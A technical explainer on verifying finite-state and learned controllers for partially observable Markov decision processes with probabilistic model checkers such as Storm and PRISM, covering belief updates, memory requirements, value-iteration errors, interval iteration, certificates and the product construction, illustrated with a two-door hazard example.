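# Verifying learned and finite-memory controllers with probabilistic model checking: what the guarantees cover

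## Decisions under partial information, and controllers with limited memory

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system meets a stated requirement, using a mathematical model of the system's partly random behavior. It can be used to check controllers, the parts of robots, schedulers or software agents that pick the next action from the sensor data so far. Many controllers are now neural networks trained by machine learning, and an engineer can learn little about how they will behave by inspecting their weights. To calculate the probability that such a controller does harm, an analyst must first precisely describe the controller, its surroundings and what passes between them. The theory of decisions under partial information provides a way to do this.

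A small example contains most of what the theory has to deal with. An agent faces two closed doors. A hazard is behind the left or right door, with probability 1/2 each, and does not move. The agent can take sensor readings, each of which gives the hazard's side correctly with probability 0.85, independently of earlier readings, or open a door, which ends the problem. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) posed the problem with a tiger behind one door and a large reward behind the other. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) assigned values to the outcomes: +10 for the reward, −100 for the tiger and −1 for each reading. In both papers, however, the game restarts after a door is opened, with the tiger again placed at random.

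### From Markov chains to POMDPs

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing what happened earlier would not improve a forecast of what comes next. In the example, the state is which side the hazard is on and whether a door is open yet. The *actions* are taking a reading, opening the left door and opening the right door. An *observation* is what the agent receives after an action, here the word "left" or "right" from the sensor.

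Suppose first that the agent must take exactly one reading and then open the door on the side opposite the reported hazard. The hazard is on each side with probability 1/2, the reading is correct with probability 0.85, and these two random outcomes determine how the run ends. This is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next and no choices left open.

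In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent sees the current state and picks an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. The two-door problem is trivial as an MDP because the agent sees the hazard and opens the other door. It becomes difficult as a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), where the agent sees only an observation, which several states may share.

*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) builds a POMDP from three parts: an ordinary MDP $M$, a finite list $Z$ of what the agent might observe, and a function $O$ that gives each state exactly one entry from that list. Although $O$ is deterministic, a sensor that errs 15% of the time can be modelled by making its latest reading part of the state. The state "hazard left, last reading right" then has the observation "right", and the 0.15 becomes the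 probability of moving into that state. The number of states grows only polynomially.

The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is any rule that uses the history to choose an action, possibly at random. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from all finite sequences of actions and signals to probability distributions over actions. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule is stored or computed, so a lookup table and a neural network both qualify.

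### Belief

Much of a history is usually irrelevant. In the two-door problem the order of the readings makes no difference to where the hazard probably is. What does matter is the *belief*: the probability of each hidden state given the history. Bayes' rule updates it at every step. If the belief was $b$, the agent took action $a$ and then observed $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

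The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results sum to 1.

In the example, a reading does not move the hazard, so updating the belief only requires reweighting. If $b$ is the probability that the hazard is on the left, a "left" reading changes it to $0.85b/(0.85b + 0.15(1-b))$. From a starting value of 0.5, one "left" reading gives 0.85, a second gives about 0.970 and a third about 0.995. A "right" reading cancels a "left" one, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. After $k$ more "left" readings than "right" ones, the hazard is on the left with probability $1/(1 + (3/17)^k)$, where $3/17 = 0.15/0.85$.

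Statisticians call a summary of this kind a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has the correct belief, no further detail about its past would help it predict the state or earn more reward. An agent could thus treat the belief as a fully visible state and solve an ordinary MDP. But beliefs are probability distributions, which form a continuum, and the standard methods for MDPs need a finite list of states.

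### Why the agent needs memory, and how much

In an MDP, as Junges and colleagues recall, some policy that looks only at the current state attains the highest possible probability of reaching a good state while avoiding bad ones. This no longer holds under partial observation. An agent at the two doors that acts only on its latest reading opens the safe door with probability at most 0.85, however long it waits, because its latest reading is no more reliable than any other. Choosing at random does not raise this probability. Two readings that agree would justify more confidence, but the agent needs memory to know that it has had two.

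The loss can be far greater than in this example. Cassandra and colleagues point out that even the best policy that treats observations as if they were states can perform arbitrarily badly. A little memory sometimes recovers part of the loss. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) contains a small example in which the best memoryless policy reaches the target with probability 37/64, about 0.58. A policy that treats only its first step differently reaches it with probability about 0.64. *My Brain is Full* (2013) reports many instances in which policies with a finite scratch memory do significantly better than the best memoryless policy.

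How much memory an agent needs depends on its goal. With the rewards and penalties used by Kaelbling and colleagues, and with later rewards discounted (worth less than earlier ones), the optimal policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two observations. If the sensor is right only 65% of the time, the necessary lead rises to five. They also warn that nobody knows how to bound the size of an optimal policy of this kind in terms of the size of the problem.

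If readings carry no penalty and the aim is to maximize the probability of opening the safe door, a larger lead is always better. The agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy attains 1. Asadi and colleagues call getting arbitrarily close to 1 limit-sure winning, and attaining 1 almost-sure winning. They also prove that the two coincide in POMDPs that reveal each visited state to the agent with some positive probability. In the two-door example, if the sensor occasionally revealed the hazard's side with certainty, the agent could wait for that signal and open the safe door with probability 1, without needing any memory.

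Every finite-memory controller fails under a stricter requirement, in which the game repeats and the agent must keep opening doors forever without ever opening the wrong one. But a policy that waits for a lead of two in the first round, three in the second, and so on succeeds with probability above 0.96. Its risk in a round with required lead $k$ is less than $(3/17)^k$, and these risks add up to less than 0.04 over the infinitely many rounds.

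Any policy with finitely many memory states succeeds with probability 0. If it opens a door in a given round, it does so after a finite string of readings that could also have occurred, with positive probability, while the hazard was behind that door. A round can begin in only finitely many memory states, so there is a smallest such risk, and it is positive. The agent runs at least that risk in every round, so it eventually opens the wrong door. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) uses the same argument for fully visible MDPs with infinitely many states. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) cites POMDPs where the agent receives no informative signal and some infinite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1, but every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0.

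That result is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because it concerns requirements over an infinite future. The main theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues shows that when the goal is a high long-run average reward, for any margin of error, however small, some finite-memory policy comes within that margin of the optimum. The theorem does not limit how many memory states this takes. For goals that the agent must meet with probability 1, *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that memory exponential in the size of the POMDP is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, both for reaching a target and for staying out of danger forever. No bound exists when an event only has to recur forever with positive probability, as in the repeated two-door game. For many goals, no algorithm can find an optimal policy in general, so engineers fix a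 finite amount of memory and look for a good policy within it.

### The finite-state controller

A *finite-state controller*, or controller for short, is a policy with finitely many *memory nodes*. In the notation of Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, it is a tuple $(N, n_I, \alpha, \delta)$, where

- $N$ is the finite set of memory nodes and $n_I$ is the one in which the controller starts;
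- $\alpha : N \times Z \to \mathrm{Distr}(A)$ is the action table, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each node and observation;
- $\delta : N \times Z \times A \to \mathrm{Distr}(N)$ is the memory-update table, which gives a distribution over the next node for each node, observation and action.

At each step, the controller is in a node $n$ and receives an observation $z$. It draws an action $a$ from $\alpha(n, z)$ and then its next node from $\delta(n, z, a)$. Either draw may be deterministic. With $k$ nodes, the action table has $k \cdot |Z|$ entries and the update table has at most $k \cdot |Z| \cdot |A|$, so you can print and read the whole policy. For the rule "read until one side leads by two", three nodes are enough, for leads of −1, 0 and +1.

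Each of these nodes represents a range of beliefs that require the same behaviour, and does not contain a belief itself. Using memory for distinctions that would not change what the agent does is wasteful. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) uses this idea to derive a lower bound on the loss from limited memory. Given sets of beliefs that require different actions, the loss is at least a product of three quantities: the loss from a wrong action, the frequency with which such beliefs arise, and the share of the uncertainty between them that the memory cannot resolve.

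One of their examples allows an exact answer. An object moves around a ring of $K$ cells, and the agent earns 1 for each step at which it names the right cell. A reading gives the position outright with probability $q$; otherwise it gives only the latest displacement, which is useless to an agent that has forgotten the previous position. With $B$ bits of memory, that is $2^B$ nodes, where $2^B$ divides $K$ and no reading is ever lost, the best controller falls short of the optimum by

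$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on each later step. On a ring of 16 cells, a controller with 8 nodes loses half of all it could have earned from the displacement readings. With 16 nodes it loses nothing. Real problems seldom have such a clean threshold, though Junges and colleagues found on a range of standard test problems that a small amount of memory was often enough.

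### Four kinds of policy

The literature uses several words for policies with memory, and they do not mean the same thing.

| Policy | What passes from one step to the next | Can it be a finite table? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Nothing; the current observation decides | Yes, with one row per observation |
| Finite-memory | One of finitely many memory nodes | Yes, as an action table and an update table |
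| Belief-based | A probability for every state | Only in special cases |
| Recurrent network | A vector of real numbers | Not in general; a table usually approximates it |

A *memoryless* policy for a POMDP is a controller with a single node. A *finite-memory* policy is any policy that a finite-state controller can represent, and its memory need not be a record of the last few observations. Under the rule of the two-reading lead, the readings left, right, left, right, right give the right side a lead of one, so the agent should read again. With one more "right" at the start, the lead is two, so the agent should open the left door. The last five readings are the same in both cases, so a policy that remembers only those five cannot distinguish them. Longer alternating sequences cause the same problem for any longer window of readings, but the three-node controller handles all of them. Chatterjee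 and colleagues call policies that use such a window *finite-recall* and show that, for long-run averages, they cannot always come close to the optimum, even though finite-memory policies can.

A *belief-based* policy chooses its action from the current belief alone. The belief is a short list of numbers, one per state, but these numbers can take infinitely many values, so the policy may need unlimited memory. In the two-door problem, each possible lead gives a different belief, and an agent that tracks the belief exactly must be able to count without limit. A belief-based policy becomes a finite table when the beliefs fall into finitely many regions such that, within a region, the same action is best and each observation leads to the same next region. Kaelbling and colleagues obtained their two-door controller this way, from a solution over the continuum of beliefs.

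*Recurrent-network* policies come from machine learning. A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden vector $h$ of $d$ real numbers, updates it with each observation, and computes action probabilities from $h$. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such networks as state machines with an infinite space of memory. Training may lead the vector to hold information similar to that in a belief, but the vector is not itself a belief. On a computer its entries have finite precision, so it has finitely many possible values. With 64 entries of 32 bits each, there are $2^{2048}$ of them, far too many for a usable table. An engineer who wants a table has to build a smaller controller that imitates the network.

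### Why a proof instead of test runs

A table is useful because someone can prove things about it. Once a controller fixes every choice in a POMDP, the result is a Markov chain, called the *induced Markov chain*, and the model determines the probability that it ever reaches a bad state. For a recurrent network, as Hudák and colleagues note, analysts usually have to estimate that probability from simulated runs. Such estimates are weakest where safety matters most, because many runs are needed to show that failures are rare. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below roughly $3/n$, so a claim of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a comparison of verification programs, puts the failure probabilities of highly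 reliable systems between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-20}$ or lower, and warns that plain simulation of such events becomes impractically long, imprecise or even incorrect. The rarity of failures does not affect a calculation that covers every state of the model, though a large number of states may make it impractical. The calculation also covers only the model, whereas a test on the physical machine at least samples real operating conditions.

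## What a probabilistic model checker computes, and how exact the answer is

Programs that carry out this calculation are called *probabilistic model checkers*. They take a model and a property and return either a verdict (the property holds or fails) or a probability. PRISM and Storm are two of the best known.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides model checking into three steps. First, the user describes the system in a modelling language, as variables and rules for changing them, and Storm expands this description into a list of all reachable states and the probabilities of moving between them. Second, Storm simplifies the list and solves a set of equations that depends on the property being checked. Third, it can report extra information, such as the policy that attains the best value. The paper's example is the children's game Orchard,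 in which the players try to pick sixteen pieces of fruit before a raven has taken five steps. About a hundred lines of description expand to 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. Players who always choose well win with probability 0.6314, which Storm computes in about 0.015 seconds once it has built the model.

PRISM is older than Storm, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) name it as an inspiration in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. They made Storm open source in 2017 after five years of development. Storm can read PRISM's modelling language, which has become the usual one in the field, so an analyst can often run the same file through both tools. Storm also accepts Petri nets, fault trees, small probabilistic programs and JANI, an exchange format that several groups of tool developers designed together.

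Both tools offer several *engines*, which differ in how they store the model. A sparse engine lists every transition with positive probability. A symbolic engine uses decision diagrams, which store repeated structure only once. For example, the 44,954 transitions of Orchard fit into a diagram with 946 nodes. Diagrams can hold enormous models if the models are regular enough, but arithmetic on them is often slow. Storm uses its sparse engine by default. Both tools also have a "hybrid" engine, but Storm's corresponds to PRISM's sparse engine. In a 2019 comparison of tools, Storm solved more problems than its competitors and was generally faster. PRISM could do some things that Storm could not at the time, including checking the richer of the two logics described next.

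### Requirements as formulas

A model checker needs the requirement as a formula. The requirement that the agent opens the wrong door with probability at most 0.05 becomes

$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F\ \mathit{wrong}\,],$$

where *wrong* is a label on the states in which the wrong door is open, and $F$ means "at some point". Replacing the bound with "=?" asks for the probability itself.

This formula belongs to *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). PCTL formulas are built from state labels and the operator $P_{\le p}[\psi]$ or $P_{\ge p}[\psi]$, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The $P$ operator is true in a state if a run from that state satisfies $\psi$ with a probability within the bound. Inside it, $\psi$ has one temporal operator, which requires something to hold at the next step ($X$), at some point ($F$), always ($G$), or until something else happens ($U$), possibly with a limit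 on the number of steps. Since $P[\dots]$ is true or false in each state, the user can nest it. For example, $P_{\ge 0.99}[\,G\ P_{\ge 0.9}[\,F^{\le 20}\ \mathit{charged}\,]\,]$ requires a robot to stay, with probability at least 0.99, among states from which it would reach its charger within 20 steps with probability at least 0.9.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a whole run and lets the user combine statements about time freely. The formula $G\,F\ \mathit{charged} \wedge G\,\neg\mathit{crashed}$ means that the robot keeps returning to its charger forever and never crashes. To find the probability of such a formula, a model checker translates it into a finite automaton that follows the run, and adds the automaton's state to the state of the model. In a Markov chain, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group again and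 again. The model checker identifies the groups that satisfy the formula and computes the probability of reaching one of them. Most other questions in both logics also reduce to questions about reaching certain states.

### From a chain to linear equations

The three-node controller reads the sensor until one side leads by two readings, then opens the other door. The two sides are symmetric, so its induced Markov chain needs only five states. Three of them record the number of correct readings minus the number of wrong ones, which can be −1, 0 or +1. The other two are the end states *safe* and *wrong*. Each reading raises the difference by one with probability 0.85 and lowers it by one with probability 0.15. The agent opens the safe door at +2 and the wrong door at −2.

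To find the probability of reaching *wrong*, the model checker first considers which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It searches backwards from *wrong*. Any state this search does not find has probability 0 because it cannot lead to *wrong*. Here, *safe* is the only such state. A second backward search, from the states with probability 0, finds every state from which the run might still avoid *wrong*. The remaining states have probability 1, and here the only one is *wrong* itself.

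Each remaining state gets one equation: its probability is the average of the probabilities of its successors, weighted by how likely each successor is.

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

For the two doors this gives

$$x_0 = 0.85\,x_{+1} + 0.15\,x_{-1},\qquad x_{+1} = 0.15\,x_0,\qquad x_{-1} = 0.15 + 0.85\,x_0.$$

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives $x_0 = 0.0225 + 0.255\,x_0$, so $x_0 = 9/298$, or about 0.0302. The controller meets the requirement of at most 0.05. Similar equations give averages, such as the expected number of readings from the start, $e_0$. It satisfies $e_0 = 2 + 0.255\,e_0$, so the agent takes about 2.68 readings on average.

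The search for states with probability 0 saves time and also ensures that the equations have only one solution. If a controller keeps reading forever and never opens a door, its equations require only that each state's value be the average of its successors' values. They therefore hold whenever all states have the same value, whether 0, 0.7 or 1. The true probabilities are always the smallest solution, which is the only one left once the program sets the value to 0 in every state that cannot reach the target.

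The search can also show whether some requirements hold without arithmetic. From every lead, three equal readings in a row are enough to open a door, so the three-node controller eventually opens one with probability exactly 1. This is true whether the sensor is right 60% or 99% of the time.

### Why checking is easier than searching

The equations are linear because the controller is fixed. If the model contains choices, as an MDP does, each equation takes the maximum or minimum over the available actions. Model checkers can still solve such equations, but the solution assumes that whoever makes the choices sees the full state, which an agent in a POMDP does not.

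Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The difficulty arises even when the agent learns nothing from its observations, so that its policy is a list of actions of any length. For any computer program, one can build a POMDP in which a list exceeds the threshold only if it spells out a complete run of the program, from start to halt. Deciding whether such a list exists would mean deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. A search through longer and longer lists will eventually find one that exceeds the threshold if one exists, but otherwise it may go on forever.

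Some POMDPs can be much easier. Storm explores the beliefs that an agent can reach and computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability. Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of Orchard in which someone steals fruit at random before the game begins, unseen by the players. The two bounds met at 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for players who can see the trees. The bounds are not guaranteed to meet on other models.

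Checking one given controller avoids this problem, because the number of operations needed to solve linear equations grows only polynomially with the number of states. The number of states can still become very large. Searching through all controllers of a fixed size is still hard, though no longer impossible.

### Calculation compared with simulation

Simulation avoids the equations: run the controller in the model many times and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency $\hat p$ after $n$ independent runs is likely to be from the true probability $p$:

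$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the probability to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.65 million runs, the number that brings the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality down to 0.01. Another decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. The inequality holds for any $p$, and fewer runs are enough when failures are known to be rare. The two-door controller fails with probability 0.0302, so about 194,000 runs would be enough by the usual normal approximation. Solving three equations instead gives this probability exactly, as a fraction.

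If a controller completes 512 runs without a failure, the $3/n$ rule only puts its failure rate below about 0.6%. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs would pass all 512 about 8% of the time.

The number of runs a simulation needs does not depend on the number of states. Simulation works on models far too large to write out, and on policies that have no finite table. Its answer can always be wrong, but the developer knows how large that chance is. A model checker's numbers can also be wrong, but they come without any such measure of the chance of error.

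### How a computed probability can be badly wrong

Elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, takes roughly $n^3/3$ multiplications for $n$ equations. For a chain with as many states as Orchard, that is nearly four trillion multiplications, unless the program exploits the many zero coefficients. Most model checkers therefore use *value iteration*. They start with the value 1 for target states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly replace each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. Each round needs only one multiplication per transition.

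After $n$ rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps. The values therefore approach the true probabilities from below. For the two doors, the computed probability of opening the wrong one is 0.0225 after two rounds, 0.0282 after four, and within a millionth of 9/298 after sixteen.

The program cannot measure how far its values are from the exact answer, so it usually stops when a round changes them by less than some small amount, in absolute terms or relative to the values themselves. Storm's default is a relative precision of $10^{-6}$, according to Hensel and colleagues. A small change may mean that the values are nearly right, but it may also mean that they are converging slowly.

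A single state shows the difference. Suppose that at each step the system succeeds with probability $10^{-7}$, fails with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to $10^{-7}$. A program that stops once the absolute change is below $10^{-6}$ therefore returns $10^{-7}$.

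A relative test does better, because the first change is as large as the value. After $n$ rounds the value is $\tfrac12(1-q)$, where $q = (1 - 2\cdot10^{-7})^n$, and the next round adds $10^{-7}q$. That increase drops below a millionth of the value when $q$ falls to about 5/6, after about 912,000 rounds. The program then stops and returns 0.083, one sixth of the right answer.

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so if the target is a crash, stopping too early makes the controller look safer than it is. In the example, a system that crashes half the time would appear to crash once in ten million runs.

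Some solvers avoid this failure by removing self-loops. They rewrite the equation so that the state's value appears only on the left, which immediately gives $x = 10^{-7}/(2\cdot10^{-7}) = 0.5$. But if the system alternates between two such states, neither has a self-loop, and value iteration still fails. A robot that repeats a long patrol with a tiny risk on each round produces a similar cycle with many more states.

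A stricter threshold does not solve the problem in general. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that, whatever threshold the user picks, the result can be arbitrarily far off because some models converge too slowly for it. Yet according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), variants of value iteration are the default in both PRISM and Storm, and until about a decade earlier the popular tools had no sound rule for stopping it. Agreement between the two programs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since both may stop too early for the same reason.

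Most models are not like this. Volk and colleagues compared value iteration with two other methods on the Orchard model, and all three results agreed in their first six decimal places. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314.

### Bounds from both sides

The simplest remedy is *interval iteration*, which two research groups discovered independently and published in 2014. It runs value iteration twice, once from 0 upwards and once from 1 downwards. The true probability always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. The preliminary search for states with probability 0 is essential, because without it the upper value for a controller that reads forever would stay at 1.

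Interval iteration is safe, but it doesn't speed up models that converge slowly. In the one-state example, the first round gives an interval from $10^{-7}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, which rules out almost nothing. At the round where the relative test stopped, the interval still runs from 0.083 to 0.917. Narrowing it to a width of $10^{-6}$ takes about 69 million rounds.

The method in *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after $n$ steps. For each state, it divides the probability of having reached the target by the probability of having been decided either way. The smallest and largest of these ratios over all states bound the probability that an undecided run will eventually reach the target. In the example, the two probabilities after one step are $10^{-7}$ and $2\cdot10^{-7}$, so the ratio is 0.5. Since there is only one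 undecided state, both bounds equal 0.5 immediately. On larger models, the ratios differ from state to state and the bounds take longer to meet. In the paper's experiments on a large set of benchmarks, the method was a reasonable alternative to interval iteration.

*Optimistic value iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) first runs ordinary value iteration until it would normally stop. It then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests the guess with another round. If no state's value rises, the guess is an upper bound. If any value rises, the method continues with a stricter threshold and guesses again later. In the example, ordinary value iteration stops at $10^{-7}$, and the guess might be $1.1\cdot10^{-6}$. Another round raises this to almost $1.2\cdot10^{-6}$, so the guess fails, as does every guess below 0.5.

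The test works because averaging preserves order. If one set of values is at least as high as another in every state, it still is after a round of averaging. A sequence started from the guess never rises, and one started from 0 never exceeds it. The sequence from 0 approaches the true probabilities, so they must lie at or below the guess.

Storm offers all three methods. Hensel and colleagues found that they often take little extra time, partly because a user who can trust the bounds may ask for fewer decimal places.

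### Rounding errors and exact fractions

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually calculate with *floating-point numbers*, which have a limited number of binary digits. The standard 64-bit format, for example, stores 0.1 with an error of about $5\cdot10^{-18}$. Over millions of operations, such errors can become noticeable, and an interval that should contain the answer may then miss it.

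One solution is to control the direction of rounding. Modern processors can round every result down or every result up. If a program rounds down when computing the lower bound and up when computing the upper bound, the true value stays between them. The interval may become slightly wider, and in bad cases it may stop shrinking before it reaches the width the user asked for.

Another way is to store every number as a fraction of two integers, so that no rounding occurs. Storm can solve the equations by elimination using these fractions. It also offers *rational search*, which computes an approximate solution, converts it to nearby simple fractions and checks whether these satisfy the equations exactly. If they don't, it repeats the approximation with higher precision. For the two doors, an exact method returns 9/298. On larger models, the integers can become very long and use up the available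 time and memory.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 standard problems and counted an answer as incorrect if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1% of that value. The table shows the results for Storm's default engine with three kinds of solver.

| Solver | Correct | Incorrect | Out of time or memory | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
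| Default | 73 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound (bounds from both sides) | 73 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Exact fractions | 43 | 0 | 39 | 14 |

The four wrong answers came from a widely used tool with its ordinary settings, on the field's benchmark problems. The sound methods still gave two wrong answers because they used floating-point numbers. Exact arithmetic with fractions gave none but solved far fewer problems. Anyone checking a controller of moderate size can reasonably try exact arithmetic first and fall back on bounds if it runs out of time or memory.

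### Proofs of correctness and certificates

Even when a method is correct, its implementation or published description may contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues report a subtle omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which caused trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also mention that interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta, another model checker, never finishes on some inputs.

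They responded by proving an implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof begins with the definition of an MDP and extends to low-level code that uses floating-point numbers with directed rounding. It shows that the true probability always lies between the two numbers the code returns. It does not show that these numbers come close together, because with rounding they might not. They did come close together in all 49 tests, on models with between a million and a hundred million states, and the code was about as fast as the unverified versions. Other parts of mcsta remain unverified, including those that read the model and prepare it for interval iteration.

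A *certificate* is data that a model checker produces along with its answer, so that a simpler program can confirm the answer. The model checker itself can then be complicated and even unreliable. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that work for every finite MDP, and so also for every finite Markov chain.

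For an upper bound, the certificate is a list with one number $x(s)$ for each state, where target states have the value 1. The checking program computes one round of averages and confirms that no value rises, which is the same test that optimistic value iteration applies to its guesses. A lower bound needs more than the reverse test. In the case of the controller that reads forever, the value 1 in every state passes that test, although the true probability is 0. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank $r(s)$, which limits its distance from the target. For a Markov chain, the conditions for every state $s$ outside the target are

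$$x(s) \le \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x(s'),\qquad r(s) \ge 1 + \min_{s'} r(s'),\qquad x(s) > 0 \Rightarrow r(s) < \infty,$$

where the minimum covers the possible successors of $s$. A finite rank means that some path leads to the target. No state of the controller that reads forever can have one, so the only lower bound that passes is 0.

In the one-state example, the value 1/2 and the rank 1 are enough, with value 0 and infinite rank for the failure state. The checking program only has to confirm that $10^{-7}\cdot 1 + 10^{-7}\cdot 0 + (1 - 2\cdot10^{-7})\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Because the two sides are equal, 1/2 is both an upper and a lower bound. If a faulty program returned $10^{-7}$ as an upper bound, the test would fail, because substituting $10^{-7}$ for 1/2 on the left side gives nearly $2\cdot10^{-7}$, which exceeds the claimed bound.

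Producing valid certificates was harder than checking them. The checker uses exact fractions, and many certificates from ordinary interval iteration failed because of rounding errors. Directed rounding helped, as did a slower form of iteration in which each new value is a mixture of the old value and the average, which keeps the values moving steadily in one direction. With both changes, or with an exact method, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing a certificate typically made the exact method up to twice as slow, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow. During development, failed checks also led the researchers to bugs in their own additions to Storm.

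Chatterjee and colleagues also proved in Isabelle/HOL that any certificate meeting the conditions gives a correct bound, and derived a separate checking program from the proof. The program usually takes less than 30 seconds to check a certificate for models with up to about a million states. For models with more than ten million states, Storm usually runs out of time before producing a certificate. The proof does not cover Storm's translation of the user's description into a list of states and transitions, or the code that writes and reads the files. If Storm translates the description incorrectly, the checker will confirm a correct bound for a model the user did not describe.

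## Encoding a controller and its environment as one Markov chain

The user can also describe the wrong system. The user has to combine the POMDP and the controller into the Markov chain that the model checker analyses. This construction is short, but it has several plausible versions, and these do not all give the same probabilities.

### The product construction

For an arbitrary policy, Junges and colleagues define the induced Markov chain with one state for every finite path through the POMDP, because the policy's choices may depend on the entire history. This makes the chain infinite. A finite-state controller stores only its current memory node from that history, so each state of the chain only needs to record a pair $\langle s, n\rangle$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $n$ is the node. With $|S|$ environment states and $|N|$ nodes, the chain has at most $|S| \cdot |N|$ states.

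One step from the pair $\langle s, n\rangle$ works as follows.

1. The environment's state fixes the observation, $z = O(s)$.
2. The controller draws an action $a$ with probability $\alpha(n,z)(a)$.
3. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$.
4. The controller moves to node $n'$ with probability $\delta(n,z,a)(n')$.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of reaching $\langle s', n'\rangle$ by way of $a$. Several actions may lead to the same pair, so the transition probability is a sum over actions:

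$$P(\langle s,n\rangle, \langle s',n'\rangle) = \sum_{a} \alpha(n,z)(a)\cdot \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\cdot \delta(n,z,a)(n').$$

In an example from Junges and colleagues, the environment is in state $s_1$ and the controller is in node $n_1$. The controller picks action $a_1$ with probability 0.5, which leads to $s_2$ with probability 0.6, and the controller then stays in $n_1$ with probability 0.5. The chain therefore moves from $\langle s_1,n_1\rangle$ to $\langle s_2,n_1\rangle$ with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.15$. The other outcome of $a_1$ has probability 0.4, and a second action, $a_2$, has outcomes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With two possible nodes after each outcome, the eight products are 0.15, 0.1, 0.175 and 0.075, each occurring twice, and they add up to 1.

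The chain includes the hidden state, which the controller never observes, because the model checker needs it to determine whether an open door is the wrong one. In the formula, $s$ affects the controller only through $z$, so the controller uses the same table entries in any two states that share an observation. Rewards and costs carry over to the chain too. Hudák and colleagues give each pair the probability-weighted average reward of the actions the controller may take there.

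### The two-door problem in full

Let the sensor be right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$. The controller reads until one side leads by $k$ readings and then opens the other door. Its memory node is the lead of "left" readings before it has counted the latest one. For $k = 2$, both tables fit into one:

| Node | No reading yet | Latest reading "left" | Latest reading "right" |
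|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | cannot occur | read, go to 0 | open left door |
| 0 | read, stay at 0 | read, go to +1 | read, go to −1 |
| +1 | cannot occur | open right door | read, go to 0 |

In general the controller needs $2k-1$ nodes, numbered from $-(k-1)$ to $k-1$. For $k = 1$ one node is enough, because the latest reading alone determines which door to open.

The error for $k = 2$ follows from looking at two readings at a time. Starting from a lead of 0, both are correct with probability $p^2$, and the agent opens the safe door. Both are wrong with probability $q^2$, and it opens the wrong one. Otherwise they cancel, and the agent is back where it started. If $x$ is the probability that it eventually opens the wrong door, then $x = q^2 + 2pq\,x$. Since $1 - 2pq = p^2 + q^2$,

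$$x = \frac{q^2}{p^2+q^2}.$$

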